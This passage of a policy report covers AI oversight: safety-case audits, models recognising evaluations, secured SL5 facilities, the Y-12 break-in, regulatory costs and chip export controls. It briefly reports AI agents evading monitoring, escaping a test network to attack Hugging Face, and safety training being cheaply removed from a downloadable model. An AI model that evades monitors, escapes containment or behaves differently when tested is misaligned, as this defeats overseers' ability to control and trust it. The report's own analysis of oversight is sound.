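Some people who want stricter oversight oppose relying on safety cases, even with outside auditors who could halt development. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that blocking dangerous releases may come too late and does nothing about the theft of a company's research. He adds that nobody knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. In his view, auditors would have to make judgements with no principled basis while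 under pressure to let work continue, and companies would gain the auditors' approval to carry on dangerously.

The burden of proof would work as intended if auditors refused approval whenever they found no compelling argument, but Westover predicts that they won't refuse. The Nimrod safety case supports his prediction, since it went through even with an independent adviser involved. In Gujarat, auditors became much more honest when their income stopped depending on the companies they audited, which gives some reason for hope.

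### What tests of a model can prove

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments a developer could make that a model is safe: it is incapable of causing a catastrophe, safeguards would stop it from causing one, it would not cause one even though it could, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. Existing tests support some of these arguments much better than others.

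A developer can show that a weak model is incapable of a dangerous task if skilled testers try hard to make it do the task and fail. This argument becomes less convincing as models get closer to having the capability, because the testers may not have found the best way to draw it out. A developer can test safeguards by attacking them. It is much harder to show that a capable model would choose not to cause harm, since the evidence comes mainly from how the model behaves when people are watching.

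Models can often tell that they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models transcripts from tests and from ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Those models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may well be better. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend tracking how often models recognise tests and setting a level at which the work must stop.

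Gujarat's auditors faced a similar problem because plants knew when they were coming and could switch on their pollution-control equipment for the day. This is one reason unannounced visits are useful. The nearest equivalent in AI is examining records of a model's real work. A model would find it harder to identify this work as a test, but the records may not include the rare situation in which it would do something dangerous.

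Even a perfectly realistic test has statistical limits. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent trials, a reviewer can be 95 per cent confident only that it misbehaves less than about 0.3 per cent of the time. A model that carried out a million tasks a day could still misbehave in up to about 3,000 of them. Most of those failures might be harmless, but the tests would not have ruled out a serious one.

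New uses also bring new failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that the company built for long tasks and gave to some of its employees. The model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to write new tests, and added monitoring before restoring limited access. A single review before release would have relied on the earlier tests.

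A bad test result is therefore much stronger evidence than a good one. A reviewer who watches an agent evade Heron's monitoring can confidently say that the monitoring is inadequate, but can't confidently say that Heron is safe for every use. This is partly because, on Long's account, engineers normally assess a system for specified conditions and intended uses, while a general-purpose model has a huge range of both. An adequacy review is more feasible for one training run on a known network than for a public release.

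### The auditors and their access

An auditor who can only send questions to a model learns little about the company's precautions. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors also need to examine a model's internal workings and how its developer built it. To review Heron properly, auditors would need a version without its safeguards, the agents' logs, the training records, a full list of incidents, and private conversations with staff. A reviewer who relied on OpenAI's public reports would have missed most of the losses of control that California alleges.

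Giving reviewers access to model weights creates a security risk, because each additional person with access is someone a foreign intelligence service might recruit. A developer can reduce this risk by making reviewers work on its premises with its equipment, but then the developer controls what they see.

No reliable count exists of the people who can do compliance audits or adequacy reviews. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office study the supply of assessors every year. A compliance audit involves checking records and computer security, which many audit firms can already do. An adequacy review requires people who understand how frontier models fail, and developers want to hire the same people.

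The total number of reviewers required is small. If ten developers each had 20 full-time reviewers, the country would need 200. A shortage is therefore less certain than critics suggest, though it would still be hard to find 200 experts independent of the companies quickly.

Oversight in established systems has suffered when governments didn't provide enough capacity. Mitch and colleagues report that the federal office protecting American health records lost 30 per cent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while breaches and complaints rose. At one point it had 60 investigators for the whole country. In the federal programme that approves cloud computing services, delays led some agencies to use services without approval. The payment card industry relied on scanning software that sometimes missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.

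Government standards can also become outdated. The US Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, and an AI standard that old would predate ChatGPT.

RAND also assessed four ways to improve security at AI developers.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | High | High | High |
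| Approval required to sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgement, informed by case studies and 17 interviews, few of them with people working at AI companies at the time. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that there is too little public data to show which existing system produces the best security. The ratings concern protection against theft, misuse and compromise, so they are weaker evidence about models that misbehave on their own.

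Compliance audits are feasible now and could begin before enough people are qualified to judge whether companies' safety frameworks are adequate. To be useful, they would need frameworks specific enough for a company to fail the audit. A legislature could require each developer to state how quickly it will detect an escape and how it will stop a run, and then have an auditor test both claims without warning.

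## Secured facilities for AI training and testing

If an audit finds that an AI could easily escape a developer's test network, someone still has to build a better one. Several groups have proposed training or testing AI in specially protected buildings, on networks with no outside connection. These proposals address two dangers: intruders or thieves could reach the AI, which is a problem of security, and the AI could get out, which is a problem of containment.

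A facility can have security without containment, and vice versa. A guarded data centre with a fast internet connection might keep out spies but let an AI agent attack a company in another country. A computer with no network connection in an unlocked office would contain the agent, but anyone could steal the computer. The attack on Hugging Face was a failure of containment, since it didn't require anyone to break into OpenAI. Most of the detailed proposals, however, are mainly about security.

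### The five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) introduced the scale that most of this work uses. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop from stealing its weights.

| Level | Attacker the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and disloyal employees |
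| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

Weights are worth stealing because they are expensive to produce and cheap to run. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and an estimate that implies a thief could have run it for under a cent per thousand words. Weights are also easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. They fill terabytes, so nobody can memorise them, and most employees can use a model without being able to copy it. Even so, the weights of at least one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly by 2024.

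The levels are based on published research and 32 interviews with government specialists, security experts and AI company staff, who sometimes disagreed significantly. The levels are informed judgements about what would stop each attacker, and an attack could prove them wrong.

Companies don't publish which security level they have reached. In her May talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and approaching SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which works with the companies on security, and she based the estimate on what she had seen of them. The estimate is now a year and a half old.

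Other specialists are also pessimistic. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, published by the nonprofit that runs the task force, states that current best practice falls short of SL5. It predicts that developers will automate AI research before they reach that level. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that drew on 21 experts, concludes that AI data centres are not on track to withstand the most advanced state attackers. These assessments aren't fully independent, since some people worked on more than one of the projects.

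### A draft standard for SL5

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out what a developer would need to withstand an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. The developer they have in mind is close to fully automating its AI research. Security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, though they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

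| Part | Main requirements | Why it takes years |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Windowless, shielded rooms like those used for government secrets, with double-door entrances and alarms | Builders have to include the shielding from the start |
| Network | No connection to outside networks; weights kept in separate enclaves that run only approved software | Each enclave has to fit in one facility, which affects where a company can train |
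| Hardware | Chips that protect a model even if the computer around them is compromised; checks on suppliers and parts | Chip makers need years to develop new security features |
| Staff | Five levels of vetting and monitoring; two people for the most sensitive tasks | The company has to build a vetting programme and work within employment and privacy law |

The draft also calls for a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave, so that copying the weights would take too long even if the other defences failed. The limit is still undecided. At one megabit per second, one terabyte of weights would take about three months to copy out. A one-megabyte document would take eight seconds, so the limit would do much less to protect ideas.

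The task force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Companies would have to start the slow work well before they knew whether they needed SL5. IAPS adds that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and companies are building data centres at an unprecedented rate.

Cutting the network off from the internet would provide some containment as well as security. But Thiergart and colleagues leave measures designed specifically for misaligned models to later versions of the standard. In her talk, Thiergart said that no facility could contain a superintelligent system indefinitely. She thinks strong containment could allow time to find a better solution.

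The draft leaves three large questions open:

- Can a private company vet its staff well enough, or does it need the government's help?
- Can anyone reliably detect attacks hidden in the outside data that a developer brings in for training?
- Can a company secure long-distance links between its sites against a hostile state? If not, it would have to move large amounts of data on physical media, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

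The draft would also have the company's own head of security or site security manager certify the facility's compliance, and it is unclear how much assurance that would give compared with government accreditation. A developer that adopted the standard voluntarily would have far better defences but would still be at grade 1 on the scale of oversight.

### Running finished models, and official guidance

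Protecting a finished model is easier than protecting the whole process of developing one. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 facility that would only run trained models. It would rely on strict internal partitions, one-way data links, and as few features as possible. RAND concludes that existing technology is good enough to build one.

The facility would have limited connectivity and fixed software, and few people could enter it. RAND therefore recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It would suit a military analyst better than a company serving millions of customers, and it would be of little use to researchers who constantly change their software.

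The US government has started to write guidance for ordinary AI data centres. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), examines threats to the computers, storage and networks. It leaves the site, building, supply chain and staff to a related project. NIST released the draft in July and took comments until 25 September.

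The guidance is voluntary for private companies. It recommends, among other things, that a person approve critical steps, such as putting a model into use, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein. The firm points out that earlier NIST guidance became mandatory for some federal contractors, so this guidance could too.

More specific guidance is needed because the usual security standards miss some of what happens in training. During a long run, a developer regularly saves checkpoints, copies of the model that allow training to resume after a fault. A thief could steal any of them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) finds that existing standards don't adequately cover these copies. A company could therefore pass a respected security audit and still have poorly protected checkpoints.

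### What secured facilities cost

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo estimates that building full-scale SL5 facilities for the government would cost tens of billions of dollars. This is a rough figure from a supporter of the idea, made before any detailed design. American AI data centre operators were already planning to invest hundreds of billions a year when IAPS wrote, so the largest companies could probably afford such facilities, but a small developer could not.

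The larger drawback may be slower research. Thiergart thinks that American security clearances take too long for the AI industry, and that dividing up information as secret government programmes do would reduce productivity too much. Developers also employ many foreign researchers whom they can't easily replace, and few engineers want to move to the desert to work beside a data centre. Under the SL5 draft, programmers could not write and run code interactively inside an enclave, because the code would first have to be tested and approved.

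Thiergart and colleagues try to limit the slowdown by keeping most research outside the enclaves, in a less restricted part of the isolated network. Nobody has yet measured how much slower a developer would be at SL5. This matters because delay can cost far more than compliance, as in the earlier break-even example.

Secrecy could also make outside checks harder. Under the draft, only people with the company's highest clearance could enter the protected areas without an escort, so an independent auditor would need either that clearance or an escort who recorded everything the auditor did. Staff with access to the most sensitive material could face restrictions after leaving, which might discourage whistleblowers. A law could address this by giving government inspectors their own right of entry and protecting anyone who talks to them.

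Keeping a powerful model in a closed facility also concentrates control over it. The SL5 draft assumes that developers will increasingly make money by using their best models for internal research, so outsiders might never use the most capable ones. Requiring two people for sensitive actions protects against one rogue employee, but it doesn't protect the public against a chief executive or government official who can give orders to both.

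### Ideas, published models and released products

Even perfect security for model weights would leave a developer's ideas exposed. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival that learned two years' worth of new techniques could match a model's performance with about an eighth of the computing.

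Ideas can leak through a casual conversation, a conference talk or a glimpse of a screen. Thiergart mentions a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents on chip design. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing knowledge as the main defence, so that few people have all of it. Basic measures impose little burden, but protecting ideas from the most capable states could mean restricting researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect this to reduce productivity more than protecting weights would.

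A secured facility cannot protect a model whose weights are already public, because anyone can download them. RAND excludes such models from its analysis for this reason. A facility also does not make a released model safe. A customer can misuse a model without stealing it, and a developer that gives an agent internet access has deliberately let it act outside the facility. The developer still needs safeguards on what the model will do and people who monitor how customers use it.

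### The break-in at Y-12

Expensive security can also fail to keep intruders out. The Y-12 complex in Tennessee processes and stores uranium for the American nuclear weapons programme. It planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012 and had long been considered one of the country's most secure sites. Early on 28 July that year, three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences and defaced the building that holds the highly enriched uranium.

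DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), by the Department of Energy's internal watchdog, describes a series of failures:

- A fixed camera covering the area had been out of order for about six months.
- A guard using another camera failed to notice the protesters, although they appeared on the screen.
- Another guard silenced an alarm without looking outside.
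- Guards who heard hammering on the wall assumed it was maintenance workers.
- The first officer to arrive noticed the protesters only when they walked up to his vehicle and surrendered.

The site's management had made such failures more likely. One contractor ran the cameras and alarms while another employed the guards. Both contractor and federal managers knew that a lot of equipment needed repair. Federal officials told investigators they could no longer make the contractor fix it if there was a substitute, such as sending a guard to look. Headquarters received favourable reports based on the contractors' self-assessments.

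The follow-up inspection also went wrong. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) confirmed that the questions and answers for a test of the guards' knowledge had leaked. Someone found a copy in a patrol vehicle the day before the test, according to Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012). Investigators found no evidence that the guards' employer had tried to cheat, but doubted the credibility of the contractors who denied any such intent.

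More money didn't fully solve the problem. A later audit, the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015), found that the site had spent over $50 million on upgrades without developing the required plan for making its security systems work together, according to *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* by POGO, a group that monitors government waste.

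The protesters did not get into the building or try to take uranium, so the last barrier held. One break-in is also too little evidence to estimate how often secured sites fail. But most of the faults were in maintenance, training and supervision, and an AI facility could have the same ones. The SL5 draft's self-certification is uncomfortably similar to the self-assessments at Y-12. Frequent false alarms may also have made the guards complacent, and staff who monitor thousands of AI agents could face the same problem.

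Surprise tests by outsiders would help security. Nevo proposes that American intelligence and military specialists try to break into strategically important AI systems every three months. The specialists would use a hostile state's methods and sometimes start with an employee's credentials. The operator would have to fix serious flaws quickly. These tests would reveal more than checking that a camera is sending a picture, which is roughly how Y-12 tested its equipment.

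### Requiring secure facilities by law

A legislature could require a certain security level for any model above a capability threshold. Nevo argues that market incentives alone are too weak, because a company bears only part of the harm if someone steals or tampers with its model. If a foreign state planted a hidden flaw to use in a future war, the company's peacetime profits would not suffer. A company that spends heavily on security when its rivals do not may also fall behind them. When Nevo wrote, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

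One difficulty is that a developer may discover that a model is above the threshold only after training it in an ordinary data centre, when it is too late to protect the training run. Lawmakers could use the amount of computing as an early warning, although that measure has weaknesses. Nevo also suggests small government facilities that could take in models found after training to need protection.

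Requiring SL5 immediately would amount to a ban on frontier training, since no developer is known to meet that standard. A law that started at SL3 and became stricter on fixed dates would be more realistic. Thiergart suggests rewarding companies that improve their security, for example with cheaper power or exemptions from some building rules. Rewards would be easier to pass than a mandate, but a company could turn them down.

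Reporting rules would be cheaper and could start sooner. According to IAPS, OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities after a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had acted alone. IAPS recommends that AI companies and governments share information about both breaches and near misses. A government that knew about near misses could base security requirements on what attackers were actually trying.

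### Isolated government test sites

According to Broadband Breakfast, Representative Jayapal's framework would create a National AI Charter Authority that would run the isolated tests high-risk systems must pass before release and collect fees from companies. Officials and certified nonprofits could also test systems already in use. Her office's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026) describes around-the-clock federal oversight, and Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* adds that the government would control a kill switch.

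Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, supports the plan because banks, drug makers and nuclear operators already have to meet public conditions before doing business. Government testing would also prevent a company from choosing a lenient auditor or limiting what the auditor sees. A good site would provide containment during these tests, when testers might deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour.

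But the company would already have trained the model and probably used it internally by then, so the government's site would not have contained the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Moving the weights to a second site would also create another copy for spies to steal. And a model on an isolated network can't do everything it would do on the internet, so the tests might miss some failures.

The framework doesn't define "AI company." The government would also need enough expert staff to avoid long queues. President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson have opposed legislative restrictions on the industry. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the new Congress, which is too few to override a veto without Republican votes.

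A milder plan has had support from both parties. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a June 2026 draft that would have set up a federal programme for public and private laboratories to evaluate AI systems together. The draft would also have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's existing testing body. A programme like this could train testers and develop methods before Congress decided whether to make government tests compulsory.

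### A shared or state-run laboratory

Nevo's proposal goes furthest towards state ownership. The defence or energy department would lead construction of secure data centres, which the government would own and public-private partnerships would run, like the national laboratories that do nuclear research. The government is better placed than a company to provide counterintelligence and physical protection, and several developers could share a facility that none wanted to pay for alone. Companies could still train models elsewhere unless Congress banned it.

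A stricter version would allow frontier development only in one shared or state-run laboratory. This would be grade 5, like the government's nuclear monopoly under the 1946 act. A single laboratory could end the race between American companies and let inspectors focus on one site. Researchers could spend more time on safety without losing customers to a domestic rival.

Concentrating development in a single laboratory would also make a mistake or an attack more serious. Thiergart fears that sabotage at a critical moment could permanently set back the leading American project, and this danger would be greater if there were only one. A single laboratory would lose the benefit of competing approaches to safety, and whoever controlled it would control the most capable models. The government would have to supervise itself, a worse conflict of interest than the one that led Congress to break up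 the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974.

Nevo would begin with a feasibility study and small pilot facilities that run models but don't train them from scratch. The pilots would cost much less than the full programme and would not interfere with private development. They would also show how much SL5 security slows people down before a legislature had to decide whether to require it.

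## Costs to innovation, and enforcement across borders

A developer that moved its work into a secured facility might fall behind foreign rivals that did not. Opponents of strict rules fear that useful innovation will suffer and that dangerous work will move to countries without such rules. Economists have measured the effect of Europe's data-protection law on innovation. The best evidence on whether dangerous work would move abroad comes from weapons treaties and American controls on chip exports.

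### Europe's data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and began to enforce in May 2018, governs how companies use personal data. Companies need a legal basis such as consent, must let people see and delete their data, and face fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher.

In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. After the law took effect, monthly deals for EU ventures fell 26.1 per cent relative to those for American ventures, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary by the journal's publisher, INFORMS. The fall was about 31 per cent for ventures that relied more on data and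 30 per cent for those up to three years old. Investors reacted much less between the law's adoption and its enforcement.

Measuring Europe's fall relative to America can exaggerate the total loss. Suppose each side would have had 100 deals, and investors move ten from Europe to America. Europe then has 18 per cent fewer deals than America, although the total hasn't changed. The economists found a similar gap between the EU and the rest of the world, so diversion to America probably doesn't explain the whole fall.

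European investment might also have slumped for unrelated reasons. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by comparing industries that depend heavily on data with industries that don't, on both sides of the Atlantic, since a general slump would affect both kinds. It finds a 19.2 per cent relative fall in financing rounds that included American investors but no European ones.

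Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from July 2016 to October 2019. When the GDPR took effect, over a third of the available apps disappeared, and the rate at which new apps arrived fell by 47.2 per cent. The number of new apps that became popular fell almost as much, so the losses included apps that people would have used. Using a model of the market, Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the value they got from apps.

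These figures are probably too high. Google was removing outdated apps from its store at about the same time, and Apple's store had no comparable drop. There was also no good comparison group, because the law covers any company that handles Europeans' data, wherever it is based. But the researchers' survey of 650 German developers suggests the law had some effect. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had already developed.

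Established companies suffered less. *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024) covers about 277,000 companies with patents in 31 countries. Profits fell by 2.1 per cent at technology companies that were more exposed to European consumers, while their sales did not change. The effect faded after about a year, which suggests that much of the cost was a one-off investment in new systems. Smaller companies seemed to bear most of the cost, though the data contained too few of them to be sure. Frey and Presidente don't claim to have proved that the law caused the fall in profits.

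All four studies measure the law's costs but not the value of the privacy it protected. They are good evidence that a broad rule can discourage small companies, at least for a time, but they can't show whether the law was worthwhile.

### What AI rules would cost a developer

The same percentages are unlikely for frontier developers. Many apps earn so little that one legal bill can make them unprofitable, whereas a frontier developer can spread the bill over billions of dollars of spending. The GDPR also restricted the use of personal data, which companies sold or used to sell advertising. Among the German developers who relied on advertising, 38 per cent reported lower revenue. A safety audit doesn't restrict what a developer can sell, though a refusal to let it release a model would.

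The small number of frontier developers also makes each one more important. Customers hardly notice the loss of one app among millions, but they would lose a fifth of their choices if one of five frontier developers left the market. Averages from a large market can't predict whether a frontier developer would leave.

There are few direct estimates for AI. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) put the cost of complying with the strictest version of the Act's rules for general-purpose models at 0.07 to 1.34 per cent of the total investment in a model. For a $1 billion model, that would be $700,000 to $13.4 million. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules, and it made the estimate before the EU had agreed the final text.

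Other estimates may be no more reliable. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls compliance-cost estimates "notoriously unreliable". Its author asked three language models to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours needed to follow two sets of rules, including a federal reporting rule. The models' estimates were consistently much higher than the official ones. This shows how far estimates can differ, but it is weak evidence that the official figures were wrong.

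An adequacy review with the 20 full-time reviewers per developer suggested earlier would cost about $10 million a year for each developer. This assumes that each reviewer costs $500,000 a year, an invented but generous figure.

| Developer | Yearly spending on AI development | Cost of the review as a share |
|---|---|---|
| At the threshold of the FRONTIER Act's top tier | $3.3 billion | 0.3% |
| At the threshold of its middle tier | $333 million | 3% |
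| A new entrant | $50 million | 20% |

The FRONTIER Act would exempt the new entrant from such a rule, which the company could reasonably call ruinous. Mert Demirer, an economist who studied how the GDPR changed companies' use of data, similarly suggests in an article for MIT Sloan that policymakers may want to exempt companies based on size. Even with an exemption, investors may hesitate to fund a new entrant if they expect it to reach the threshold soon and don't know what an assessor will ask for.

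None of these figures includes the cost of delay, which was by far the largest cost in the earlier break-even example. No study has measured it for a frontier model. Other industries are only a rough guide to the costs of regulation. Select-agent research became more expensive under strict rules, but safety rules explained only part of the rise in nuclear construction costs.

### Whether companies would leave

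The GDPR applies to companies with European customers wherever those companies are based, so a company can't escape it by moving unless it also gives up those customers. Frey and Presidente found a cost even in their main sample, which contained no EU companies.

Abiri cites a May 2023 report that OpenAI's chief executive warned the company might leave the EU if the rules were too strict. OpenAI has since written a governance framework designed to meet those rules. A company can easily threaten to leave without doing so, and legislators should give more weight to what companies do after a law passes.

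Factories are a better test of relocation, since a factory can move abroad and still export to its old customers. Abiri, who argues for stronger AI rules, cites a 2017 review in which Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato concluded that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. But those rules usually let companies keep producing. A developer would have a much stronger reason to move if a licensing rule stopped it from training its next model.

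But rules that apply through customers, like the EU's AI Act, do little about a model that a developer trains abroad and uses only in-house. To prevent accidents during training, a country would have to either persuade other governments to adopt similar rules or control something that every developer needs.

### What weapons inspectors can detect

Three treaties show how much international control depends on what inspectors can find.

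The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. It defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Its inspectors aim to detect the loss of that amount within one month if the material is ready for use in a weapon, three months if it is in spent fuel, and a year if it is low-enriched uranium. The deadlines reflect how long a country would need to turn each material into a bomb.

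To find missing material, inspectors compare a plant's records with what they weigh and sample, but measurement error limits what they can detect. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA therefore also uses seals and cameras.

Undeclared plants are harder to find. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside its inspected sites until the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then developed stronger powers, including wider access and environmental sampling, but they apply only in countries that accept them.

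The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also has inspectors. They visit declared chemical plants, and by July 2023 they had verified the destruction of all the stockpiles that member countries had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. This is a major achievement, but two cases show the weakness of relying on declarations:

- Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and a joint investigation by the UN and the convention's inspectorate held the Syrian government responsible.
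- Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in September 2017. Six months later someone used a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it.

In both cases investigators identified the chemical only after the attack. To identify it earlier, they would have had to find a small undeclared supply. The convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, but no country has used this power.

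The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and has no inspectors. The Soviet Union, which helped negotiate it, expanded its weapons programme after signing and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme largely from defectors, the first of whom left in 1989.

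Countries spent years negotiating inspections for biological weapons, but the United States rejected the draft agreement in 2001. It argued that inspectors would not catch cheats and might expose companies' secrets. AI developers could make the same objections, since data centres, like laboratories, can use the same equipment for harmless or dangerous work.

### Can a bedroom be a laboratory?

Koonin puts AI beyond biological weapons on this range. He argues that "a bedroom (or a bunker) can be a laboratory" and that inspectors have nothing to look for with AI.

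The H100, a widely used Nvidia chip released in 2022, performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training if it runs at 40 per cent of its rated speed. At that rate, one H100 in a bedroom would take about 8,000 years to perform the 10^26 operations that several American laws use as their threshold. Finishing in 100 days would require about 29,000 H100s.

Koonin's own example, a model with 70 billion adjustable numbers, is much smaller but still expensive to train. Training takes roughly six operations per adjustable number for each word fragment in the training data. With 15 trillion fragments, as Meta used for a model of that size in 2024, the total is 6.3 × 10^24 operations. At $2 an hour for each chip, renting the chips would cost about $9 million, and the cloud company would know who had paid.

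The largest sites are far bigger. Epoch AI, a research group, ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. Belfield thought in 2024 that a training run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. A country couldn't easily hide such a site's power supply and cooling from satellites. The few companies that make the most advanced chips also know at least who first bought them.

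Koonin is right that finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. The 29,000 chips in the example would draw about 40 megawatts, no more than many ordinary data centres, and newer chips need less power. A 10^26 run is therefore already much easier to hide than the largest runs, and it will get easier.

Belfield describes ways to check how chips are used. Each advanced chip would have an identity number in a registry, and auditors would check a random sample to see whether any had gone missing. Data centres would send auditors reports on how heavily they used their chips. In one proposal, an auditor would send mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that didn't answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but nothing about the customer's work. These are proposals, so nobody knows how well they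 would work against a state determined to cheat.

AI doesn't have one place on the range, because different activities need very different resources.

| Activity | What it needs | What outsiders could detect | Closest treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training one of the largest models | A data centre of hundreds of megawatts | The site, its power supply and its chip purchases | Nuclear |
| Training a model at the 10^26 threshold | Tens of thousands of older chips, or fewer new ones | Chip purchases and cloud records, if someone keeps and checks them | Chemical |
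| Modifying or running a downloaded model | From one chip to a few servers | Very little | Biological |

Koonin's claim fits the last row. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Meta model for under $200, using a single chip. Someone working in a bedroom can't produce a frontier model but can make an existing one more dangerous. International control would therefore have to concentrate on who trains the largest models and whether they publish the weights.

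### How quickly others catch up

By one measure in 2026, the best downloadable models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Researchers estimate such a lag by checking when a downloadable model first matches a closed model's earlier score. The gap may be longer than average for particular skills, and a developer can train a model to do well on popular tests. The lag for a dangerous capability could therefore be longer or shorter than four months.

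Suppose a regulator holds back an American model for six months because it could help criminals break into computers. After about four months, criminals could download a similar model, possibly without safeguards. The first four months of delay would still give software companies time to repair flaws, but the last two would do little to prevent misuse unless the regulator could also stop people from publishing the other model. Honest users would also lose less during those two months, because they could download the other model too. A long delay therefore has less benefit and does less harm when a similar model is soon available elsewhere.

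How far foreign developers lag behind matters much less for accidents during development. A domestic rule that prevented another attack like the one on Hugging Face would be useful even if they caught up quickly.

The best downloadable models come mainly from well-funded companies, many of them Chinese, that train them in data centres and choose to publish the weights. The short lag therefore also does not show that individuals can compete with large companies. The companies' governments could restrict publication, and training depends partly on access to advanced chips.

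### Controlling the supply of chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. This is the closest available test of whether governments can control AI development by limiting access to the resources it needs, and the results so far are mixed.

One problem is that the government has wanted to allow some sales. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. If the approved chips were each as fast as an H100 and could all work together, they could perform 10^26 operations in less than four days.

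Another problem was that a Chinese company that couldn't buy the most advanced chips could apparently rent them in another country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand moved up the list of importers as demand in China fell. A 2023 rule had banned exports to other countries "for" a company based in China, without specifying whether that included renting.

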